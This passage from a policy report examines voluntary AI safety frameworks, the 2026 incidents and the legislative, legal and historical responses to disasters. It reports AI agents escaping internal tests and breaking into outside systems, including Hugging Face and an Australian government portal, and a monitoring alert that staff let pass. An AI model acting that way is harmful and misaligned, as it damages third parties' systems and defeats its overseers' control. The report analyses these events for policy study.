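Companies reply that some early thresholds were poorly specified and needed correcting. This is reasonable up to a point, since they wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience of testing for these dangers, and Amodei has described how Anthropic's lists of requirements went wrong. Stelling and colleagues accept that some revisions may be legitimate, but point out that outsiders can't tell unless companies list the changes and explain them.

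One way to tell is whether the new threshold is clearer than the old one. Google DeepMind's revised threshold for AI research is no clearer, because it drops the old version's example of how much acceleration would count. The company's announcement nevertheless described its thresholds as "sharpened".

Anthropic's main argument for dropping its pledge was that its stopping would not reduce the total risk if less careful developers carried on. The clauses about competitors use similar reasoning. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says it is generally sensible for a company to ask how much risk its model adds to what already exists. If a rival already offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, the company may add little risk by lowering its own.

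This argument works better for misuse than for accidents. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest safeguards, much as a buyer of dangerous DNA can look for a supplier that doesn't screen orders. But if each developer might lose control of its own model, each one adds to the total risk. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of such an accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is about 4.9%. If one developer stops and the others continue, it falls to about 3.9%, a reduction of about a fifth.

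That benefit could disappear if the other four hurried to win the missing company's customers. If the chance of an accident at each rose from 1% to 1.25%, the total would be back at about 4.9%. But a pause might instead persuade some of them to slow down. Amodei believes that good examples spread. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies often became more interested in the practice afterwards. He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi agrees that it sometimes has, but objects that by staying at the frontier Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race.

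Stelling and colleagues warn that judging safety by comparison with competitors could also lower standards across the industry, even though each company could say that it had added little risk. If one company weakens its safeguards, a second can cite the first to justify doing the same, and a third can cite both.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the idea of a coordinated pause, but neither had committed to pausing first. The Future of Life Institute notes that their proposals would take effect only if well-funded developers in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. These conditions answer the objection to stopping alone, but there are so many of them that the companies may never have to pause.

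### Whether negligence law could enforce the promises

A voluntary promise may still matter in court, since judges can treat common industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue, in a paper Wildeford cites, that existing American law could apply to careless development, to AI systems that pursue their goals in harmful ways, and to a failure to guard against malicious users. For example, a developer might be liable if it carelessly built a system that released a destructive computer worm.

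This could help with companies that don't join, since a court can hold a company to the industry's usual practice whether or not it promised to follow it. Kierans and colleagues cite a precedent from nuclear power, where operators can be liable for harm that other people cause if the plant's security was inadequate. They think AI companies should be similarly responsible when someone misuses their models. But a foreign developer with no business in the United States may be beyond the courts' reach, and a lawsuit usually comes only after the harm. The European Union abandoned its proposed AI liability directive in early 2025.

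Revisions to the frameworks also affect what a court would treat as normal practice. If all the leading developers drop the promise to pause, a company that doesn't pause can argue that it acted as its peers would have. A judge could still find the whole industry careless, as in the tugboat case of 1932, but the person suing would have a harder case.

Making safety promises legally enforceable may encourage companies to promise less. A precise commitment is easier to use against the company that made it, and California law now allows fines of up to $1 million for a large developer that breaks its own safety framework. Companies did not weaken their frameworks more often after the law took effect in January 2026. But they have made only a few revisions since then, and a company can also protect itself by making vague promises from the start.

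## The AI incidents of 2026 and the political response

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Several rivals then disclosed incidents of their own. Nobody died and the known damage was small, so the months that followed show how governments respond to a public warning about a dangerous technology when there has been no catastrophe. By early December the American government had a new voluntary agreement with the leading companies, but Congress had passed no safety law. The laws that did bind those companies had been written before the first disclosure.

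### Agents outside their test environments

The incidents involved AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person directing each step. OpenAI had weakened its models' usual refusals to measure how well they could hack. One of the models was more capable than any it had released. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed the attack and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

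Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching its test records. Within a day it had found three cases of its Claude models entering outside organizations' systems. The earliest dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Anthropic began telling the organizations on July 27, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. It later reported a fourth case, and Google and Meta also disclosed incidents.

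In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurer. The Times of Israel's *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked government medical website* reports that the portal held national totals, not patients' records. Albanese was as angry about the delay in notifying Australia as he was about the breach. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the break-in to June 18. OpenAI discovered it on August 11 and told the Australian agency on September 10, in an email to a public mailbox.

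These incidents answer part of Wildeford's question about whether there would be warning signs before AI failed badly. There were, but people missed or misjudged them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and that the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of a break-in for about three months before anyone looked. The nuclear industry had made a similar mistake at Davis-Besse before Three Mile Island.

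It is less clear whether the incidents show a danger specific to the newest models. TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reports that Matt Suiche, an engineer at an AI security company, told Reuters that similar break-ins were already possible with technology available outside the leading laboratories. If he is right, rules for a few large developers would cover only part of the danger.

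### Amodei's call for a slower pace

More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition that summer asking the American government to help slow automated AI development. In early August the government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models before release. The review's terms were still unclear in mid-September, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO* (2026).

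Amodei, who had signed the petition, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) notes that he had seen little sense in slowing down when others proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to act coherently on their own. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Trout thinks commercial insurers would cover at most a tenth of that for one company.

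The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out Amodei's plan. Each company would admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had just promised to do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI advanced. Their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not want to halt training. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to act voluntarily while legislators worked on one.

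Altman agreed, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, was more guarded. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* quotes him as saying that the details needed "working through". Rivals could easily endorse the essay because doing so did not commit them to delaying any particular model.

Anthropic later reported a larger sacrifice. In a second essay on November 30, Amodei said the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its makers intend. This is some evidence that a company will delay a model without a law requiring it, but outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway.

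### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that the executives' statements on September 12 amounted to an illegal pact, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when the leading companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

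A court might well decide that praising a rival's essay is not an agreement. The pact Amodei proposed to limit the pace of development would be much easier to challenge. Amodei had anticipated this and asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss certain safety matters. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Both positions make sense, because a company can admit evaluators on its own but needs other companies' cooperation to limit the whole industry's pace.

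The plaintiffs' complaint is about a private deal between AI companies. They accept that development should slow for safety's sake, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Rivals could escape the prisoner's dilemma that Wildeford describes by agreeing with each other, but antitrust law makes some agreements risky. A statute can impose the same delay on everyone without that risk. This is a reason to prefer mandatory rules for precautions that delay a product, however potent the product is.

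### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord at the White House. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of its text. Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor its models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats during training and use, and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team would check that the controls were working and that the company fixed any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator would also assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board would receive all the reports.

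The companies also agreed to meet to set safety standards. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, and that the companies will follow these steps whether or not a law requires it.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce the accord. Trump called it morally binding and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". When asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it, but did not name the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers.

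That omission matters because the best case for the accord depends on the FTC. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) argues that a company that makes a public promise and breaks it could face action from the agency. Government would then have some power over the companies without writing detailed rules that might soon be out of date. The essay also supports letting companies hire an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It argues that audits could find faults before they do harm and that, if something did go wrong, audit records would help a court tell recklessness from bad luck.

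The accord would have been useful at OpenAI in June, when the alarm worked but the staff let the test go on. A team with the authority to get problems fixed might have stopped the test. The board committee is a sensible addition too. At Peach Bottom, the nuclear inspectors first warned Philadelphia Electric's management in 1984, but did not write to a committee of its board until 1988.

But the auditor only has to judge whether controls are "operating as intended", so a company could pass with undemanding controls. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness and seems to have achieved little. Each AI company also chooses its own auditor, who may hope to be hired again.

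The Cato Institute also has doubts about the accord. Nobody has said who decides whether controls are robust, what penalty a company would face, or whether a good audit would protect it from prosecution. A new developer could refuse to sign, and small developers had no part in writing the terms. The institute worries that the vague terms give the president wide freedom to punish companies he dislikes, for example through export controls. The White House could therefore enforce the accord according to which companies it favors rather than how careful they are.

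The accord's four promises do not include telling the public or a system's owner when an agent has broken into that system. So Australia's main complaint about OpenAI would have been just as valid if OpenAI had kept all four.

### State laws written before the incidents

Binding law addresses disclosure more directly. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all passed laws on the most capable models without waiting for a mass-casualty AI disaster. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the state laws.

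| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
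| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, document safety tests, report serious incidents |

The incidents did not produce any of these laws. Even the Illinois bill, which became law in July 2026, already existed in June, when The Decoder mentioned it in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The three state laws leave the main safety decisions to the company, which writes its own framework, decides what level of risk is tolerable and chooses the safeguards. The company must then follow the framework it has published. Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit, which is voluntary under the White House accord.

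Reporting deadlines would have mattered only if the incidents had to be reported. OpenAI told the Australian agency about the breach 30 days after discovering it, while California's limit is 15 days and New York's is three. But these laws require reports to state officials, not to foreign victims. California's SB 53 also treats a loss of control as a critical incident when it causes death or injury, so a developer might not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody. The rule could therefore exclude some of the most informative near misses, even though it was meant to help legislators learn from them.

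The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million.

Older laws may also apply. Duball reports that a class action accuses OpenAI of breaking a California law on unauthorized computer access when its agents entered Hugging Face. Even without new AI legislation, the case could establish that a developer is responsible for what its agents do.

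### The European inquiry

The European Commission is making the first serious attempt to enforce an AI law over the incidents. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. It received their replies on November 24.

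On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month but might wait until January. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which carries the story, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information". At that point it had not opened a formal investigation, found a violation or imposed a fine.

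The case may depend on whether the Act covers tests. It exempts some research, and some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. This position is reasonable but not well suited to preventing accidents, because the law would apply only after containment had failed. The people who spoke to Bloomberg argued more broadly that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

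Timing could be another difficulty. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026), the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The Hugging Face breach happened before then, so the companies may argue that the Commission cannot use those powers in response to it.

### Bills in Congress

Congress was considering a federal AI law before the incidents. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes its safety rules, which would cover developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and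 hire a licensed auditor every six months to check whether they followed it. The draft defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in any of several ways, including an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight.

Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasted a year. That is a much stronger incentive than New York's fine. But the audit rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. The chemical security rules expired this way in 2023.

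Most of the opposition concerned another part of the draft, which would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labor unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours. Congress had already refused twice to override state AI laws, once in a Senate vote of 99 to 1. In 1977 and 1978, universities and their critics also fought over whether federal law should override state law, and the dispute helped to defeat the genetic engineering bills.

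The incidents did not end the deadlock. The sponsors split their draft into separate bills and put the safety rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The draft was already seven weeks old when the Hugging Face breach became public, so the breach did not prompt the bill, though it may have made it more urgent. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that eleven of the other bills passed a House committee in July but had not reached the floor by mid-September, when the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a hearing. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

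Other proposals were stricter. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. This bill, too, would override state laws. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and to pause advanced AI development until federal rules were in place.

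The elections of November 3 made a law more likely but did not guarantee one. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, although a voter angry about a local data center may not care much about safety tests. Trump still opposed strict federal rules, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster.

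### Approving models like drugs or aircraft

The hardest question in these bills is whether AI developers should need permission in advance, as makers of drugs and aircraft do. In June, Amodei had cited aviation as a model for testing AI before release.

The Hugging Face incident shows a gap in that comparison. OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, so a government that checked models only before release would not have been involved. American drug law had a similar gap until 1962, which allowed Merrell to give away thalidomide that the FDA had not cleared.

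Amodei takes a similar position in his November essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarizes his proposals for a law. A developer would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, give outside evaluators access, and meet safety thresholds before going further. The government could block a model that failed independent tests. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build an even more capable one.

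Critics of these proposals disagree about what is wrong with them. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the waiting periods are too short and would still let progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object more fundamentally that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what a model might do in future. They fear that companies would carry on as dangerously as before, but with official approval.

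Frances Kelsey could delay approval of the drug thalidomide without proving that it was dangerous, and an AI agency could likewise put the burden of proof on the developer. But Kelsey could describe what better evidence would look like. If nobody can do that for a future AI model, the agency would have to refuse almost every model or accept evidence it knew was weak.

Supporters of a lighter approach also have practical objections. Trump told reporters that models were too complex for outsiders to examine easily. The Cato Institute warns that rules imposed in advance tend to be too prescriptive and hold back innovation, which was Peltzman's complaint about the 1962 drug law. A 90-day approval period might delay help that a model could give people, and foreign competitors may not have to wait.

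Industry leaders have suggested private review. Hassabis proposed an industry-wide body that would test models before release, and Musk suggested that rivals examine one another's models. Musk's idea would raise the same problems with trade secrets and antitrust law as an INPO for AI.

It is also unclear whether companies that call for strong laws will support them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's November essay. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted was a draft, written by the industry in October, that would override some state laws. The draft would also stop the government from blocking a model unless catastrophic harm was imminent. That is hard to reconcile with the essay. Zvi notes that Amodei presents his proposals as a minimum and opposes a broad override of state law. Bullock suggests that someone write the strong bill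 the essay describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

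## When a disaster leads to mandatory rules

Congress passed a steamboat law 33 days after the Henry Clay burned. West Germany took about 15 years after thalidomide to pass a law requiring licenses for drugs, and OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 had not led to a federal statute by early December. The number of victims explains little of the difference in these responses. Political scientists have studied such differences since the 1970s, and much seems to depend on what was happening before the disaster.

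### Attention, proposals and politics

The economist Anthony Downs described the rise and fall of public concern in a 1972 essay, *Up and Down with Ecology*. A problem may be serious for years while only specialists care about it. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that the government can fix the problem quickly. Later they learn how much a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. They get discouraged or bored, and their attention moves to another issue. Downs thought this was most likely when a problem hurt only a minority, as most industrial hazards do.

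If Downs was right, reformers have only a short time to get a rule passed. But he also noticed that agencies and programs set up during the excitement often outlive it. American chemical safety fits this pattern well. The rules that companies were already following in the 1990s have lasted, while later ones were repeatedly undone before their compliance dates.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews with people who worked on health and transportation policy in Washington to explain why governments take up an issue when they do. Kingdon described three largely independent processes. Officials learn of problems through statistics, complaints and crises. Specialists develop proposals, often long before the public cares. Political conditions change with elections, the national mood and pressure from interest groups. A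 large change is most likely during what Kingdon called a policy window, when someone can attach a ready proposal to an urgent problem while politicians are receptive.

This explains why some laws don't closely fit the disasters that led to them, because the proposals were older than the disasters. Kefauver's bill began as an inquiry into drug prices and passed because of thalidomide. The offshore safety management rule had been in draft since 2009 and had little to do with how BP cemented a well. The weakness of Kingdon's theory is that it is hard to refute, because once a law has passed, anyone can say that a window must have been open.

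### Which disasters moved legislators

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to find out why some disasters get much more political attention than others. His model has five factors: media coverage, deaths and damage, the scope of the disaster, how many groups join the discussion, and their attitude toward existing policy. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, most disasters with more coverage and more damage got more attention, but the internal politics of each field also made a substantial difference.

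The model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland attributed to earthquakes having more active politics. Seismologists and engineers formed an organized group that could use each earthquake to argue for research and stronger buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, so discussion after a hurricane was mostly about relief.

A major oil spill and a nuclear accident also had different results. The Exxon Valdez spill of 1989 ended more than a decade of deadlock over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Three Mile Island frightened far more people, but Congress passed no comparable statute, and most of the new requirements came from a regulator that already had the power to impose them. Neither event killed many people. The results probably differed partly because oil bills had long been stalled in Congress, and partly because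 nuclear power already had committed supporters and opponents, who drew opposite lessons from the accident.

Birkland's model mainly explains attention, which is easier to get than law. Congress can hold a dozen hearings and pass nothing.

*Policy Shock* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) collects ten case studies of responses to oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. In these cases, the responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to stronger incentives, more disclosure, reorganized agencies and tighter standards.

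*Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change* (Balleisen 2014), an early outline of the project, lists what separates significant changes from cosmetic ones. A government may already have invested in a reform that opponents had blocked. The harm may be severe, with obvious victims and villains. Advocates may have an effective story about what went wrong, and repeated crises may add pressure and give officials time to improve their ideas. People also have to see the crisis as relevant to them, which does not depend only on distance. Bhopal was far away, but a leak at another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, made it harder for Americans to regard Bhopal as India's problem.

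Balleisen also warned that the process often takes a decade or more, because the causes of a crisis and the remedies are complicated. By that standard, it is much too early to say that the AI incidents of 2026 led to nothing.

*Policy Shock* cannot show how often disasters lead to rules, because it mostly covers crises that led to some change. In the closing chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they chose such cases to study how the change happened. They accept that some crises change little and that some rules arrive without a crisis.

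### Carpenter and Sin on the 1938 drug law

The elixir deaths are the standard American example of a disaster that produced a law. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the usual story the "tragedy narrative", in which a dramatic event shows the public what can go wrong in an unregulated market and the outcry pushes politicians to regulate. A competing account, capture theory, holds that industries get the regulations that suit them.

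Carpenter and Sin complain that scholars had often repeated the tragedy narrative without testing it. Balleisen and colleagues quote their remark that the idea "remains virtually unexamined", and cite them for the point that passing a law after a disaster does not show what connected the two. A tragedy might change voters' minds, give an agency a better argument, or just coincide with a bill that was going to pass anyway.

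There is little evidence that public outrage forced Congress to act in 1938. Most people never knew that Congress was debating the drug bill. Cavers found that the New York Times had put the bill on its front page only once in five years, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the lack of coverage on newspapers' fear of losing advertising and on President Roosevelt's reluctance to make the bill a priority.

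Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* describes Daniel Carpenter's long history of the FDA as careful documentation of how officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. In 1937 the opportunity was the official report on the deaths, which presented them as avoidable and as a reason to change the law. MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives* notes that the report included a photograph and a letter about one victim. Maise Nidiffer, a mother in Tulsa, had written the letter to Roosevelt after the elixir killed her young daughter. Officials told Congress that the law had given them no power to check the medicine before it was sold, when they could have presented the same facts as a story about one careless chemist.

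Comparing what happened to different parts of the bill helps show how much the deaths explain. Cavers shows that two large arguments were still going on in 1938, although Ballentine's history says that Congress had settled most of its arguments by 1937 and had merely stalled. The FDA's supporters lost one of those two arguments outright. In January, about three months after the deaths, the House voted to leave the advertising of medicines to the Federal Trade Commission. Some members proposed civil penalties of up to $5,000 for false advertisements of harmful products. Clarence Lea, the chairman in charge of the bill, replied that "this is not the practical way to deal with business men", and the proposal failed. In most cases, the worst penalty for an advertiser's first offense was an order to stop. The Senate agreed in March.

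The other argument was about how easily courts could overturn the new regulations, and the apple growers nearly won it in June. Meanwhile, the Senate passed the requirement to test new drugs without debate.

The same Congress was therefore more generous to the FDA only on the point that the elixir had exposed. This suggests that the deaths made opposition risky only on issues to which they were plainly relevant. Drug makers had particular reason to worry about this. Cavers thought they had never used their full strength against the bill because their sales depended on public goodwill, and a complete victory might have convinced customers that the industry could not stand being regulated. Fighting a safety test in the months after the elixir deaths would have been especially likely to give that impression.

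On this evidence, the tragedy explains why the law required safety tests and may partly explain when it passed. It does not explain why the bill was introduced, why it had lasted five years, or who won the fights over advertising and the courts.

### Six conditions

The research suggests that a binding rule should be more likely after a disaster under six conditions: investigators can trace the harm to a named product or firm; the victims attract sympathy; someone has already drafted a rule; an agency is ready to explain what the law lacked; part of the industry wants the rule, or at least does not fight it; and opponents cannot credibly blame something else, such as a single operator's mistake.

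In the table, "no" includes cases in which the record shows no sign of the condition.

| Case | Named cause | Sympathetic victims | Rule drafted | Agency explains gap | Industry split or in favor | No rival explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moselle, 1838 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Law within 3 months |
| Sultana, 1865 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No | Major law after 6 years |
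| Antitoxin and vaccine, 1901 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Law in 1902 |
| Elixir, 1937 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Law within 9 months |
| Thalidomide, United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Law 3 months after the news broke |
| Thalidomide, West Germany | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Licensing law after 15 years |
| Macondo, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Rule within 6 months |
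| West, Texas, 2013 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No new federal safety law |
| AI agents, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | No | No federal law by early December |

Nearly all the cases had a named cause and sympathetic victims, so these conditions can't explain why only some led to law. They probably determine which accidents people remember as disasters. Cinchophen, which damaged the liver in one patient at a time, would not have met the first condition and is missing from most histories.

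Whether a rule had already been drafted predicts the speed of the response much better. One had been drafted before the Moselle, elixir, American thalidomide and Macondo disasters, and a binding rule followed each within nine months. None had been drafted before the Sultana, West and German thalidomide disasters, and those governments took years to act or never did. The Moselle and German thalidomide differ on only two of the six conditions. On one, the Moselle was less likely to lead to a rule, because opponents could blame the crew, and it also hurt far fewer people. But the Senate had already passed a steamboat bill, while Germany had no rule drafted.

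Blaming a disaster on something other than weak rules seems to do less to prevent new rules than one might expect. The Deepwater Horizon spill could easily be blamed on BP's carelessness instead of the rules, but the Interior Department tightened them anyway. Such explanations may influence what a rule requires more than whether there is one.

With only nine cases and six conditions, patterns in these results could easily be coincidental, and the person who filled in the table already knew how each case ended. Nobody spends years on a bill without some support in the legislature, so part of a drafted rule's apparent effect may come from that support.

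### Disasters that led to no lasting rule

Balleisen and colleagues name American mass shootings, Hurricane Katrina and Hurricane Sandy as crises that perhaps led to no significant change in regulation. The six conditions were not based on any of these crises, which makes the crises a fairer test of them.

In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The victims could hardly have been more sympathetic, and investigators knew exactly which weapons he had used. Senators soon had a bill to require background checks for more gun sales. In April 2013 it got 54 votes out of 100, but needed 60 to overcome a filibuster. Having a drafted bill was not enough. Most of the gun lobby opposed it, and opponents could point instead to the killer's mental health and the school's security as explanations. The conditions also leave out how many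 votes a law needs. If a simple majority had been enough, the bill would have passed the Senate, and Sandy Hook might now be an example of a disaster that produced a law.

The Las Vegas shooting of October 2017 met more of the conditions. The gunman, who killed 58 people, had fitted some of his rifles with bump stocks, devices that let a semi-automatic rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The National Rifle Association said the devices should face additional regulation, but it wanted the federal firearms agency to act and opposed new legislation. The agency banned bump stocks in 2018 by reinterpreting an old law on machine guns. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not cover them. Congress had not passed a ban in the meantime, perhaps because the agency's rule had removed the urgency. An executive rule is quicker to make than a statute, but this one lasted about five years.

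Congress did pass a modest gun law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. The law added checks for buyers under 21, among other measures. It supports Balleisen's point about repeated crises and his warning about how long change takes, because it came almost ten years after Sandy Hook.

Hurricane Katrina killed well over 1,000 people in 2005. The Army Corps of Engineers had built the levees that failed around New Orleans, so Congress had no industry to regulate. It reorganized the federal emergency agency the next year. Birkland (2009) writes that events with mass casualties create pressure to "do something", and after Katrina reorganization was one of the few things Congress could do quickly. The first condition, a product or firm to regulate, may therefore matter more than the table suggests, because disasters without one usually lead to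 relief and reorganization.

### Rules adopted without a recent catastrophe

The Air Commerce Act of 1926 gave the Commerce Department power to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Leaders of the airline and aircraft industries had asked for it. Before then, pilots needed no federal license to buy a war-surplus plane and sell rides in it. Many accidents involved traveling stunt pilots who did this, and each crash made the public more afraid of flying. The manufacturers believed commercial aviation would not grow until federal standards made it safer and persuaded passengers, investors and insurers to trust it.

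A voluntary standard could not have solved the aircraft manufacturers' problem, because the stunt pilots had no reason to join one and their crashes hurt everyone's reputation. The antitoxin makers were in a very similar position in 1902.

A disaster did play some part in the Act, however. In September 1925 the Navy airship Shenandoah broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 of its crew. Colonel Billy Mitchell publicly accused the military's leaders of criminal negligence, and President Coolidge appointed a board to study aviation policy. The board recommended federal regulation of civil flying, which industry leaders and the Commerce Secretary, Herbert Hoover, already wanted. The crash had nothing to do with unlicensed pilots, but it helped draw Congress's attention to aviation, much as Kingdon's account of politics describes.

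Balleisen and colleagues give another example, the Acid Rain Program of 1990, part of the Clean Air Act. It capped sulfur dioxide from power plants and let companies trade permits to emit it. Acid rain damages lakes and forests slowly, so there was no single disaster, and many utilities and producers of high-sulfur coal opposed the controls. But the politics had changed. President Reagan had resisted new controls, while George H. W. Bush had promised action. In the Senate, George Mitchell of Maine, who supported controls, had replaced Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, as majority leader. Trading also promised to make the cuts cheaper, which weakened the case against them.

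Legislators can therefore overcome an industry's resistance without a disaster. There was little resistance in 1926, and an election and a cheaper proposal were enough to overcome the resistance in 1990. A disaster matters most when an organized industry opposes a rule and nothing else is likely to change its position, as with drugs in 1937. This is less clearly the case with made-to-order DNA, where much of the industry is asking Congress for a law.

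### Laws written in a hurry

If a legislature waits for careful analysis, the public may lose interest before it acts. Mashaw's *Regulation, Logic, and Ideology* describes the problem as how to act quickly without making a massive error through hasty generalization. He thought legislators generally knew that the events causing alarm were a poor basis for a general solution. The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster* (2013) summarizes *Regulatory Breakdown*, a collection of essays that urges legislators to slow down. The book appeared after the financial crisis, the Macondo blowout and a West Virginia mine explosion that killed 29 people.

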